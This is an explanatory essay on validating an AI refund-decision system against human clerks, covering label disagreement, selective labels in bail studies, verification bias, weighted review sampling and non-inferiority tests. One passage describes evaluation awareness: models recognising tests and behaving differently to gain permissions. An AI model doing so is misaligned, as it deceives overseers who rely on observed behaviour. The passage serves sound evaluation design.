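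*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) uses the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between labels, as distinct from errors such as slips of attention. Plank avoids the word "disagreement" because it implies that the views can't all be right. She cites a study of the conclusions people draw from short texts, which found plausible variation in at least 20 per cent of its data. She acknowledges that separating errors from real variation remains difficult.

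The refund firm could separate the causes of disagreement in stages. It could first return a disputed claim to both clerks a few days later, without showing either the other's answer. This should catch most slips. If they still differ, it could give both clerks all the information that either had. If that doesn't help, it could ask each clerk whether the other's answer would also be acceptable. If both say yes, the policy has a gap. If both say no, somebody still has to settle the claim.

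*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a statistical framework that covers both tasks with one truth shared by all annotators and tasks where the truth may differ between individuals. It includes a diagnostic to assess which description better fits a given task.

### The case for keeping every answer

In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) argue against reducing differing answers to a single label. They asked online workers and medical experts how two terms in a sentence were related, for example whether a drug treats a disease. Everyone agreed on a sentence that called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus, but opinions divided on one about using DDT against typhus-carrying insects when antibiotics were scarce. The second sentence only hints that antibiotics treat typhus, and the split reflects how unclear it is. A majority label would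 have made the two sentences look equally clear.

They also warn that detailed instructions can produce agreement without improving the labels. One set of guidelines told annotators to treat geographic relations as fixed. Under that rule, a sentence about a woman who had come "here" to escape the chaos of the capital counted as placing her in the capital.

Aroyo and Welty propose keeping the number of people who chose each answer. They still mark workers who consistently disagree with everyone else as low quality. They remove the least clear sentences before rating the workers, so that nobody is rated lower for getting a difficult batch. The pattern of counts became stable at about 15 workers per sentence. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018), a later paper on the same approach, warns that too few annotators or a majority vote can hide real ambiguity.

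Aroyo and Welty go too far when they claim that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative". Their evidence is about what sentences mean, and a kettle can be cracked even if 15 people looking at a blurred photograph say it isn't. Their argument is much stronger for the scratched kettle, where the clerks agree on the facts.

Counting the answers still loses information if each person may choose only one. Suppose ten clerks vote seven to three for paying. Seven may think only "pay" is right and three only "refuse". Or four may think only "pay" is right, while the other six would accept either and split evenly when they have to choose. The vote is the same, but in the second case nobody objects to paying.

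Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, compared forced choices, in which a rater must pick one answer, with "response sets", in which the rater selects every answer that could reasonably apply. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, choosing a language model as judge by its agreement with forced choices led to a judge that performed up to 31 per cent worse than the one chosen with response sets. A model can agree with raters about which answers are acceptable and still pick a different one when each must give a single answer.

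The 31 per cent is the worst result, and some of the evidence relies on assumptions. The data on the toxicity of online comments contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often people who chose "not toxic or hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". Which model was best depended on that assumption.

The firm can fix this with little extra work by adding an "either is acceptable" option and telling clerks when to use it. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, one rating per item with a complete set of options was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings per item with an incomplete set.

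### The firm must still pay or refuse

One objection to recording divided opinion is that the firm still has to pay or refuse each claim, and it should treat customers with the same scratch the same way. A clerk or an AI can't decide which to do from a record of the disagreement alone.

The firm can meet this objection by recording in the label that both answers are acceptable and using a separate rule, such as "in doubt, pay", to decide what happens to the claim. Guerdan and colleagues similarly leave the choice of how to act to whoever uses the ratings. A website moderator, for instance, may decide to remove any comment that is toxic on at least one reasonable reading.

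The choice of rule can change whether the AI or the clerks appear to perform better. They disagreed on 100 of the firm's 1,000 claims. Suppose reviewers find both answers acceptable on 30 of those claims. The AI would pay 20 of these and refuse ten. On the other 70, the AI is right 40 times and the clerks 30 times. If both were right on the remaining 900 claims, the errors are as follows.

| Treatment of the 30 open claims | AI errors | Clerk errors |
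|---|---:|---:|
| Either answer counts as right | 30 | 40 |
| In doubt, pay | 40 | 60 |
| In doubt, refuse | 50 | 50 |

The AI is ahead under two of the three rules and tied under the third. The firm should therefore choose the rule before it sees the scores, and report the open claims separately. Blinding matters here too, because a vendor's reviewer who knew which answer came from the AI could describe its mistakes as matters of opinion.

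If the same question keeps coming up, the firm can change the policy to say whether hidden scratches count. Aroyo and Welty's warning about detailed instructions applies less here, because the firm has the authority to decide what its policy covers, whereas a guideline can't change where the woman in the sentence was. The retina specialists' case falls between these two. The disease was a fact, but the grades were a convention, so the specialists could agree on more precise boundaries between them.

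### What to record for an unresolved claim

Plank recommends keeping the separate answers, information about the people who gave them, any uncertainty they reported and their written reasons. For the scratched kettle, the firm's record might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Separate answers | Clerk 04: pay; clerk 11: refuse; clerk 17: pay |
| Would the other answer be acceptable? | Clerk 04: yes; clerk 11: yes; clerk 17: unsure |
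| Reasons | 04 and 17: the scratch was there on arrival; 11: the kettle works and the scratch is underneath |
| Information seen | Message, two photographs, refund policy of 1 March |
| Cause of disagreement | The policy does not define "damaged"; a second look found no slip or missing information |
| Reference label | Unresolved: pay or refuse |
| Action and rule | Paid, under "in doubt, pay" |
| Next review | When the policy changes |

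Three answers are enough to mark the claim as open but far too few to show how opinion would divide among clerks in general. If the firm wants to know that, it can ask 15 or so people about a small sample of open claims.

The payment should stay out of the label column. If someone later copies it there, an AI that would have refused will be marked wrong for a defensible answer, and a model trained on the file will learn that hidden scratches always deserve a refund. If the firm rules that they don't, it can use the recorded reasons to find the claims to relabel for future use. The original labels should stay on file because the clerks and the AI answered under the old policy.

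## Cases whose correct answer is not observed

A bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. That question has a right answer, though the question of whether a hidden scratch counts as damage may not. The bank therefore has selective labels, which come only from applicants its staff thought likely to repay.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) uses bail as its example. A court can observe whether a defendant returns for a hearing only if the judge releases the defendant.

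The refund firm has the same problem. Its clerks paid 40 claims that the AI would refuse and refused 60 that the AI would pay, and the warehouse inspects only refunded goods. Suppose the warehouse finds that 25 of the 40 customers had no right to a refund. On those 40 claims, the AI made 15 errors and the clerks 25. If all 60 customers whom the clerks refused deserved payment, the AI made 70 fewer errors than the clerks across the 100 disagreements. If none did, the AI made 50 more. Inspecting more refunded goods won't narrow that range.

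The firm could assume that refused claims resemble paid claims with the same recorded details. That assumption fails if clerks knew something that isn't in the file. For example, a clerk may have refused a claim because the customer admitted on the telephone to dropping the kettle. Similar claims that clerks paid would mostly be honest, so the firm would wrongly conclude that the AI was right to recommend paying this one. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such private information leads to misleading evaluations.

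A better solution is to obtain some of the missing answers. The firm could ask a random sample of refused customers to send in their goods at its expense. A bank could lend to a few randomly chosen applicants it would normally reject, and accept the losses. But a court can hardly release defendants at random, so researchers have looked for differences between judges that could substitute for random release.

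### Using lenient judges

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied bail decisions for 758,027 defendants in New York City between 2008 and 2013. New York law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would fail to appear in court. Judges released 73.6 per cent of defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on released defendants to predict who would fail to appear.

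Which judge hears a case depends largely on who is working that day. Lenient and strict judges should therefore see similar defendants when the courthouse, month and day of the week are the same. This allows a comparison in four steps.

1. Sort the judges into five groups by how often they release defendants. The most lenient group released 82.9 per cent.
2. Take the defendants whom the most lenient group released, since their outcomes are known.
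3. Let the model "jail" the riskiest of them until the release rate matches that of a stricter group.
4. Compare the remaining crime with the crime under the stricter judges.

The model only adds people to those already jailed, so nobody has to guess what a jailed defendant would have done. The second most lenient group of judges jailed 6.6 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient group, and crime was 9.9 per cent lower. The model would have reduced crime by 20.1 per cent by jailing the same number. It could also have matched the judges' reduction by jailing only 2.8 percentage points more than the most lenient group.

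Stricter judges jailed extra defendants from across the whole range of predicted risk while releasing many near the top of it, so a greater willingness to take risks does not fully explain the judges' decisions. Judges released 48.5 per cent of the defendants in the 1 per cent with the highest predicted risk, and 56.3 per cent of those released failed to appear.

The comparison depends on two assumptions. First, cases must reach judges more or less at random, and Kleinberg and colleagues found no systematic link between a judge's leniency and the recorded characteristics of defendants in these groups. Second, lenient judges must be no better than strict ones at noticing things missing from the model's data, such as a defendant's manner in court. Otherwise their skill would be mistaken for the model's. To test this, the researchers trained a model only on defendants released by the lenient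 judges, then applied it to those released by stricter judges. If the lenient judges had special insight, the stricter judges' defendants should have failed to appear more often than predicted, but on average they did not.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls the method a heuristic. The method can't evaluate a model that would release more people than the most lenient judges do, yet Kleinberg and colleagues' most striking results involve such releases. If their model ranked every defendant, crime could fall by 24.7 per cent with the same number in jail, or the jail population could fall by 42 per cent with the same amount of crime. These estimates had to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like similar released ones, and that judges would always follow the model. Kleinberg and colleagues then tried the worst case, in which everyone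 the most lenient judges jailed would have failed to appear. The estimated reductions shrank to about 14 per cent in crime or 19 per cent in the jail population.

Some defendants have almost no chance of release under any judge. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that standard corrections fail for them, and proposes filling in some of the missing labels by treating a case as a correct refusal if different experts consistently refuse it. That may be reasonable for training a model, but it is a poor way to score one against the experts, because it assumes they are right whenever they agree.

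### Showing the advice at random

An organisation can also create the variation itself by randomly choosing which cases come with the AI's advice. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses such an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge chose between cash bail and release without payment, and in a random half of cases first saw a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a formula based on age and criminal history.

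The effect on needless bail can be measured even though nobody knows which defendants given cash bail would have behaved well without it. Random assignment gives the two groups about the same share of defendants who would behave well without cash bail. If a larger share of one group is released without it and behaves well, a smaller share of that group must have received bail needlessly.

The same reasoning applies to refunds. Suppose clerks decide 1,000 claims without the AI's advice and 1,000 with it, and the warehouse inspects everything they refund.

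| | Without advice | With advice | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claims paid | 860 | 850 | −10 |
| Undeserved payments | 60 | 40 | −20 |
| Deserved payments | 800 | 810 | +10 |
| False refusals | unknown | unknown | −10 |

The two groups have about the same number of deserving customers, so ten more deserved payments mean ten fewer false refusals. Advice has therefore prevented about 30 errors, although the firm still doesn't know how many false refusals there were in either group. In general,

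false refusals with advice − false refusals without = deserved payments without − deserved payments with

For this to work, the advice must affect outcomes only through the human's decision, so customers shouldn't learn whether the clerk saw it. Advice on one claim also must not change how the clerk decides later claims, which is hard to guarantee if clerks learn from the AI. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests to make this second assumption more credible.

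In interim data on 1,891 cases, the judge agreed with the PSA's recommendation in 75.5 per cent of cases when shown it and 69.9 per cent when not, but the error rate did not change significantly.

The experiment provides less evidence about using the PSA alone, because it never made the decisions by itself. When the PSA recommended release but the judge imposed bail, nobody could observe what would have happened after release. Ben-Michael and colleagues could therefore calculate only upper and lower bounds for the difference between the PSA and the judge. These bounds were narrow enough to show that the PSA would have imposed more needless bail. Whether that made it worse overall depended on how bad each type of error was considered to be. For failures to appear, the data clearly supported the judge's decisions over the PSA's only if needless bail was considered at least 1.63 times as bad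 as a wrongful release. For new violent crime, the threshold was 0.35 times.

These results are compatible with those from New York. Kleinberg and colleagues compared their model with judges at equal jailing rates, whereas the PSA recommended cash bail more often than the judge imposed it (36 per cent against 25 per cent in the cases the judge decided without the PSA). The New York model was also trained on hundreds of thousands of local cases, while the PSA follows a fixed formula.

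### Outcomes that mislead

Even a recorded outcome can mislead, because treatment can make a correct prediction look false, just as the doctor who spread typhoid made his own predictions come true. Suppose a hospital's silent AI predicts that a patient will deteriorate. A doctor notices the same signs without seeing the prediction and treats the patient, who recovers. The record shows no deterioration, so the correct warning counts as a false alarm. Kleinberg and colleagues cite a similar concern from criminology. If judges send all young offenders to a programme that greatly reduces their risk, the data may show little link between youth and crime.

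The correct answer can go unobserved even when the AI's output is hidden, because people still act on the cases. A hospital should record what treatment each patient received and when. A reviewer can then judge whether the patient needed it, using only the information available at the time.

An outcome may also be a substitute for what the organisation cares about. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used system that identified patients with complex health needs for extra help. The system predicted the cost of patients' care rather than how ill they were. Black patients had less access to care, so less was spent on them, and they were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Correcting the disparity would have raised the proportion of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

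If the hospitals had used cost as the reference label, more accurate cost predictions would have improved the system's measured performance without fixing the bias. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined cost with predicted health, including the number of active chronic conditions. By one measure, the new label reduced the bias by 86 per cent.

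A substitute for the correct answer does less damage if its errors are random, but often they aren't. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* gives the example of using arrests to measure offending. Arrests depend on what the police do as well as on who offends, whereas a court can directly observe whether someone appears. If the refund firm relied on appeals to find wrongful refusals, it would mostly find the ones affecting customers who write confidently and know their rights.

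### Reviewing only the disagreements

Medical researchers use the term verification bias for the distortion that arises when an earlier result or decision determines which patients get the definitive test. *AI as an intervention* describes AI that screens electrocardiograms, which are cheap and common, for structural heart disease. The diagnosis requires an echocardiogram, an expensive ultrasound scan, so labels exist only for patients whose doctors ordered one.

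Suppose the AI detects 80 per cent of cases and clears 90 per cent of healthy patients. If 30 per cent of the scanned patients have the disease, 77 per cent of the AI's alarms in that group will be right. If the AI then screens everyone who has had an electrocardiogram, and only 5 per cent of them have the disease, 30 per cent of its alarms will be right.

Organisations can create a similar bias when they review their own logs if, for example, they send 100 disagreements to an adjudicator and leave 900 agreements unchecked. In diagnostics, this shortcut is called discrepant analysis. *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates* (Green, Black and Johnson, 1998) discusses a version in which laboratories retest only samples that are positive on the new test and negative on the old one.

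If the old test misses infections, a better new test will look wrong whenever it finds them. Retesting the cases where the tests disagree can correct this, but mistakes that both tests make remain and are counted as successes for both.

If only the disagreements are rechecked, the new test's score can only stay the same or rise. If the refund firm takes its clerks' answers as correct, the AI scores 90 per cent. If it settles each disagreement by tossing a coin, the AI is marked right in about half of them and its score rises to about 95 per cent, although a coin toss provides no information about refunds. Lipman and Astles (1998), in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, likewise found that the bias usually makes a test look better than it is.

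Retesting the samples on which two tests disagree can raise the measured accuracy of the test being evaluated. *Verification of the ProPneumo-1 assay for the simultaneous detection of Mycoplasma pneumoniae* describes a test for two causes of pneumonia. The test initially detected 10 of 11 infections with one of the bacteria and gave negative results for 45 of 47 negative samples. After the laboratory retested the three samples on which the tests disagreed, the published sensitivity and specificity were both 100 per cent. The final table contains 14 positive samples, although only 13 had been positive on either original test, so retesting three samples can't explain all of the change.

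Laboratories still differ in how they handle this. *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay* assigns the answer that two out of three methods support. When the first two methods agree, they already have a majority, so the third cannot expose an error they share. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* reports its investigation of disagreements but leaves the original performance figures unchanged. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* does the same. In that study, a third test agreed with the new system on 55 of 86 disagreements and with the older one on 31, but the researchers didn't reclassify any results, partly because they had applied the third test only to disagreements.

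### What the agreements add

The earlier refund examples used different hypothetical verdicts on the 100 disagreements. Suppose adjudicators now review all of them without knowing which answer came from the AI. They find the AI right on 55 and the clerks right on 35. They can't decide the other ten. Each of these is a refused claim where the customer has thrown the goods away and the file supports either answer.

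So far, the firm has counted 35 errors by the AI and 55 by the clerks. It also gives the adjudicators a random 100 of the 900 cases on which the AI and the clerk agreed, and they find that both were wrong on four. Four per cent of 900 is 36, so the firm adds 36 errors to each count and estimates totals of 71 for the AI and 91 for the clerks.

| | AI errors | Clerk errors |
|---|---:|---:|
| Found in the 100 disagreements | 35 | 55 |
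| Estimated in the 900 agreements | 36 | 36 |
| Estimated total | 71 | 91 |

The AI's known errors have roughly doubled. Its accuracy, excluding the ten undecided claims, falls from 96.5 per cent to about 93 per cent, still higher than the 90 per cent it scored when the firm treated every clerk's answer as correct.

Four errors are too few for a precise estimate. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the number of shared errors is roughly 14 to 89, which puts the AI's total between about 49 and 124. The firm will have to consider that range before it lets the AI act alone.

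The difference between the AI's and the clerks' error totals is more certain. A shared error adds one to both totals, so leaving aside the ten undecided claims, the AI makes 20 fewer errors than the clerks whether they share 14 errors or 89. Reviewing only the disagreements can therefore show which is more accurate, if the adjudicators are reliable. Cheng, Macaluso and colleagues (2001) similarly note that when only some chlamydia test results have been confirmed, measures of one test relative to another are less prone to bias. But an AI can make fewer errors than the clerks and still make too many to work unsupervised.

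### Weighting the reviewed claims

The adjudicators found 39 AI errors in 200 reviewed claims, or 19.5 per cent. The AI's estimated error rate across the log is 7.1 per cent. The raw figure is much too high because the AI and the expert disagreed on half the reviewed claims, compared with a tenth of those in the log.

To correct this, the firm divides each error by the chance that the claim had of being reviewed:

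estimated errors = Σ eᵢ / pᵢ

The sum covers every reviewed claim. For each one, eᵢ is 1 if the AI was wrong and 0 if it was right, and pᵢ is the probability that the firm would select the claim for review. That probability was 1 for every disagreement and 100/900, or 1/9, for every agreement. Each shared error therefore counts as nine errors, and the total is 35 / 1 + 4 / (1/9) = 71. Dividing by 1,000 gives the error rate. If the firm replaces the 1 for each error with its cost in pounds, the same formula estimates the total cost of the AI's errors.

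To use this formula on the warehouse's labels and skip the review, the firm would need to know the chance that clerks would pay each claim. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact estimates from selective labels only by adding two assumptions. The first is that recorded details account for which outcomes are missing, and the second is that every kind of case had some chance of being observed. The first fails when clerks act on telephone calls, and the second fails when a rule always refuses late claims. A random sample satisfies both because the firm sets the probabilities itself.

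### A sampling plan

If 40 of the 900 agreements involve expensive goods, a simple random sample of 100 will include only four or five of them on average. The firm can cover such claims better by dividing the log into groups and reviewing a larger share of the claims in some of them. Each claim goes into the first group it fits.

| Group | Claims | Reviewed | Each error counts as |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
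| AI and clerk disagree | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Both agree, goods worth over £300 | 40 | 40 | 1 |
| Both agree, rare type of claim | 60 | 30 | 2 |
| Both refuse, other claims | 70 | 35 | 2 |
| Both pay, other claims | 730 | 73 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 278 | |

The firm should define "rare" before sampling, for example as any product it has sold for less than three months. It may have few past decisions on such products, so the AI and the clerks may both be guessing. If there are only a few claims on these products, the adjudicators should review them all.

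Refusals that the AI and the expert agree on get extra attention because the warehouse never receives those goods. The firm should request the goods for the sampled refusals where it can, because weighting can't correct an error that the adjudicator also makes.

Ordinary payments are the largest group and the most lightly reviewed. Each error found there adds ten to the estimated total, so the total may jump from month to month even if the AI hasn't changed. If the firm can do more reviews, it should usually add them to this group first, unless it cares mainly about expensive or rare claims.

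Software should draw the sample, and nobody should be able to replace a difficult claim with an easier one. The adjudicators should receive agreements and disagreements in one mixed queue, with both original answers hidden. If they know that the AI and the expert agreed on a claim, they may approve it without much thought, and the firm will underestimate how often both were wrong.

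## What the dataset must show before an AI may act alone

After reviewing its log, the refund firm estimates that the AI would have decided 71 of 1,000 claims wrongly, compared with 91 for the clerks. It now has to decide whether the AI may pay some claims without asking anyone. The record supports that permission only if four premises hold:

- The reference labels are accurate enough to reveal the errors that matter.
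- Future claims will resemble the claims in the record.
- Once the AI can act, it will do what it recommended during the observer phase.
- The firm can tolerate the remaining errors, and can detect them.

### What a sample without errors proves

Suppose adjudicators check a random sample of 300 claims that the AI would pay and find no wrong payments. The true error rate could still be above zero, because the sample may have missed the errors. If the true rate were 1 per cent, the chance of finding no errors in 300 claims would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 per cent. The firm can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 1 per cent.

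A shortcut for this calculation, the rule of three, puts the upper limit at about 3/n when a sample of n cases contains no errors. If the adjudicators instead find three wrong payments in 300, the observed rate is 1 per cent but the upper limit is about 2.6 per cent. These limits are one-sided, which means the true rate is above the limit in no more than 5 per cent of samples.

| Wrong payments found | Upper limit if the sample is 300 | Sample needed for a limit of 1% |
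|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.0% | 299 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 473 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 628 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 773 |

The firm must choose the sample size in advance. If it finds an error and keeps sampling until the limit looks acceptable, it gives a bad AI several chances to pass.

A small sample is also likely to fail a good AI. An AI that pays wrongly on 0.5 per cent of claims, half the permitted rate, has a 22 per cent chance of handling 300 claims without an error. If the firm samples about 1,950 claims and allows up to 12 errors, the same AI passes about 80 per cent of the time, while one with an error rate of 1 per cent passes only about 5 per cent of the time.

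### Whether the labels are accurate enough

These limits hold only if the adjudicators recognise every wrong payment. If they recognise only 80 per cent, finding none in a sample gives an upper limit of about 1.25 per cent rather than 1 per cent. Wrongly rejecting correct payments matters more when errors are rare. If adjudicators reject 2 per cent of correct payments, a perfect AI will appear to make about six errors in 300 claims. That gives an upper limit of 3.9 per cent, so hardly any AI could pass a 1 per cent test with those labels.

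The labels don't have to be perfect, but the firm needs to know roughly how often they are wrong. It can estimate this by inspecting the goods in a random part of the sample. That part should include payments that the adjudicators approved, not just the AI's apparent errors. Reviewing more claims without inspecting the goods can't reveal mistakes that the AI and the adjudicators share.

### Whether future claims will resemble the record

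An upper limit applies only to the kind of claims the firm sampled. A new supplier or a Christmas rush can change the mix of claims. Letting the AI act alone can change it too, because customers can then profit from the AI's weaknesses, which nobody could do while clerks made the decisions. Once customers discover that the AI immediately pays anyone who sends a photograph of a broken kettle, more of them may send one.

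Suppose the AI pays 20 per cent of dishonest claims and makes no other errors. If 1 per cent of claims are dishonest, it wrongly pays 0.2 per cent of all claims. If the dishonest share rises to 10 per cent, it wrongly pays 2 per cent, even though it is just as good at spotting dishonest claims as before.

The firm can't sample next year's claims, but it can check whether the AI did as well in the last month of the record as in the first. It can also write fraudulent claims to see which ones the AI would pay. Mondaq, in legal commentary on pilots of AI agents, recommends testing unusual cases, ambiguous inputs, attempts to exceed the agent's authority and failures of connected tools. Such tests can reveal weaknesses but not how often customers will exploit them. The firm should therefore let the AI act alone only on the kinds of claims the firm has tested, and keep monitoring them afterward.

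### Whether the AI would do what it recommended

When the AI recommends paying £40 during the observer phase, the log records the recommendation but no money moves, so the log can't show whether payment software would send the £40 twice. The firm might also later tell the AI that its decisions are now final, or give it new options, such as offering half the price. Either change would make the system that acts slightly different from the one recorded.

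The firm can reduce this risk by keeping the model, instructions and available actions the same and testing the payment step on a copy of its payment system. It can then start with small payments and compare them with what the AI recommended on similar claims.

Some language models can recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A model that behaves differently during tests could gain permissions that its real behaviour would not justify. An observer phase is harder to recognise than an artificial test because the claims are real, but an agent might still notice if its emails never get replies or every tool returns the same message.

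This is probably a minor worry for an AI that only chooses between "pay" and "refuse". It is more serious for an agent that can send emails and move money, because one harmful action in 10,000 tasks could matter a lot. Comparing early live behaviour with the log is unlikely to reveal an action that rare, so the firm also needs limits that hold whatever the model does, such as a maximum payment enforced by separate software.

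### Agents that take many steps

When a task takes many steps, as driving does, the log stops being informative once the agent would choose a different step from the person. Suppose a clerk handles a claim in ten steps. At step three, the clerk looks up the carrier's delivery record, while the agent would have emailed the customer for another photograph. From step four onwards, the log shows only the results of the clerk's choice.

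Giving the agent a clerk's history and asking what it would do next tests only whether the agent can continue a clerk's work. If the firm keeps testing this way, it won't learn whether the agent can continue from its own earlier actions. It will learn little about how the agent recovers from its own mistakes, because clerks rarely get into the situations those mistakes create.

Even high agreement at each step can leave few claims that can be compared from start to finish. If the agent matches the clerk 95 per cent of the time at each step, and the steps are independent, it matches all ten steps on 0.95¹⁰, or 60 per cent, of claims. For a task with 50 steps, this falls to 8 per cent. The claims on which the agent and clerk match throughout are also likely to be the most routine.

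The firm should score the result of the whole task, because a step that differs from the clerk's isn't necessarily an error. Asking for a photograph, for example, may work as well as checking the delivery record. The firm should also count tasks, not steps, when it calculates an upper limit on the error rate. An agent that errs on 1 per cent of steps will make at least one error in 9.6 per cent of ten-step tasks, if the errors are independent. Steps in the same task often go wrong together, so 3,000 correct steps from 300 tasks are weaker evidence than one correct step from each of 3,000 tasks.

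The firm can run the agent in a simulation to see where its own choices lead, though a simulated customer may be easy to recognise as a test. The firm could instead let the agent look up records freely but require a person to approve every email and payment. The log would then record the agent's own path through each task, but the approvals wouldn't be independent judgments.

### Which errors the firm can accept

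An upper limit of 1 per cent on the error rate allows up to 500 wrong payments a year if the AI makes 50,000. Whether that is acceptable depends on their size and whether the firm can get the money back. A sample of 300 also can't rule out rare but disastrous errors. To show that an error occurs less than once in 10,000 cases, the firm would need about 30,000 cases without one. It will never have enough cases for errors that serious, so it needs a safeguard such as a spending cap.

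Some errors are also easier to detect than others. The warehouse inspects only refunded goods, so it can catch a wrong payment but not a wrong refusal. The firm could therefore let the AI pay claims but not refuse them, even if both kinds of decision have the same error rate. Mondaq distinguishes theoretical oversight, where a person could stop the agent, from practical oversight, where that person has a real opportunity to notice a problem.

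A single test on all payments can hide a group on which the AI performs poorly. Suppose the firm will let the AI pay on its own for a type of claim if the upper limit for wrong payments is below 1 per cent.

| Value of the goods | Payments checked | Wrong | Upper limit | Permission |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Under £50 | 600 | 1 | 0.8% | AI pays alone |
| £50 to £300 | 300 | 3 | 2.6% | Person approves |
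| Over £300 | 40 | 0 | 7.2% | Person approves |
| All payments | 940 | 4 | 1.0% | |

The limit for all payments together is 0.97 per cent, just low enough to pass, but only the cheapest group passes by itself. The AI made no errors on the most expensive goods, but the firm checked only 40 of them, so it knows the least about that group.

Testing more groups increases the chance that a bad one passes by luck. If the AI's true error rate were exactly 1 per cent in each of ten groups, and each group had a 5 per cent chance of passing its test, at least one would pass 40 per cent of the time. The firm should define a few groups before it sees the results and use stricter limits if it adds more. Mondaq similarly recommends agreeing on the decision rules in advance, including which problems require a repair and retest and which should pause or end the pilot. Utah, for example, has numerical thresholds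 for AI prescribing.

### Doing no worse than people

The firm could reasonably accept an imperfect AI if its clerks make just as many errors. A non-inferiority test is a way to check this. It tests whether the AI could be worse than people by more than a margin δ that the firm has chosen in advance. The AI passes if the upper confidence limit for

AI error rate − human error rate

is below δ. It is not enough to find "no significant difference" between the two, since a small sample can easily miss a large difference.

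When the AI and the clerks judge the same claims, errors that they share cancel out. On the firm's 1,000 claims, only the AI was wrong on 35 and only the clerk was wrong on 55. The difference is therefore (35 − 55) / 1,000, or −2 percentage points. Its standard error is

√(35 + 55 − (35 − 55)² / 1,000) / 1,000

or about 0.95 points. The one-sided 95 per cent upper limit is −2 + 1.645 × 0.95, or about −0.4 points. The AI passes with any margin, and even appears to be better than the clerks.

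However, the adjudicators could not decide ten claims. If the firm counts all ten as errors by the AI alone, the difference shrinks to −1 point and the upper limit rises to +0.6. The AI still passes if the allowed margin is one point, but the firm can no longer say that the AI is better than the clerks.

Whether the AI passes also depends on what it is compared with. If clerks wrongly pay 9 per cent of claims, an AI that wrongly pays 9 per cent may pass and still be too unreliable to work alone. The ETS criterion for essay scoring, which allows machine–human agreement to be slightly below human–human agreement, has the same weakness when human agreement is poor. If the firm compares each new AI only with the previous one, five replacements that are each one point worse could add five points to the error rate without failing a one-point test. The firm should therefore also set a fixed limit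 on the error rate.

#### The alternative annotator test

Sometimes the firm has several clerks' answers but no reference labels good enough to show who was right. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test for this situation, which compares the AI with each person by checking whether the AI or that person agrees better with the remaining people.

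1. At least three people label a random sample of 50 to 100 cases, and the AI labels the same cases.
2. Leave out one person. On each case, measure how well the AI and that person each agree with the others.
3. Calculate the share of cases on which the AI does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the AI. Ties count towards both.
4. Test whether the AI's share is greater than the person's share minus an allowance, ε.
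5. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The AI passes if it beats at least half of the people.

Suppose three clerks label 100 claims. The AI agrees with the other two clerks better than clerk A does on eight claims, worse on 12 and equally well on 80. The AI therefore does at least as well as clerk A on 88 per cent of claims, and clerk A does at least as well as the AI on 92 per cent. The AI beats clerk A with an allowance of 20 percentage points (t = −3.6) but not with an allowance of ten (t = −1.3).

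The choice of allowance therefore matters a lot. Calderon and colleagues use 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts, because an AI saves more money when it replaces more expensive people. That may be sensible for labelling research data, but the order should be reversed when deciding whether an AI may act alone, because experts often handle the cases where errors do the most harm.

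On nine of ten datasets, at least one of the tested 2024 models passed with some version of the instructions. The results also support testing case types separately. On images of skin lesions, every tested model passed on features related to colour but performed poorly on those related to shape, such as asymmetry.

However, the test rewards agreement. When the answers are categories, an AI scores highest by always predicting the majority vote, even when the majority is wrong. Calderon and colleagues also warn that someone could make an AI look good by comparing it with weak annotators.

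The original test requires the same people to label every case, but clerks usually handle different claims. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws at least three human labels for each case, replaces one with the AI's label and measures how much agreement changes. By default, the AI passes if the replacement is unlikely to increase disagreement by more than 10 per cent. This gives the AI more leeway on tasks where people disagree more. Agreement is measured on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. If human agreement is 0.9, disagreement is 0.1, so replacing one of three labels may reduce agreement by only 0.01. If human agreement is 0.6, disagreement is 0.4 and the permitted loss is 0.04.

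Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 95 when each used its best instructions. About 100 cases were often enough. A pass shows that the AI can substitute for one of several annotators, but the other annotators can outvote its mistakes, and nobody can do that when an AI pays refunds alone.

### Acting only when the AI is confident

The firm could let the AI act only on claims where it is confident and send the rest to clerks. But an AI that reports 95 per cent confidence may be right less often than that, so the firm can't rely on that figure alone. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) show in *Trust or Escalate* how to choose a confidence threshold from human labels. They use the method for language models that judge which of two answers is better, but it also fits refunds.

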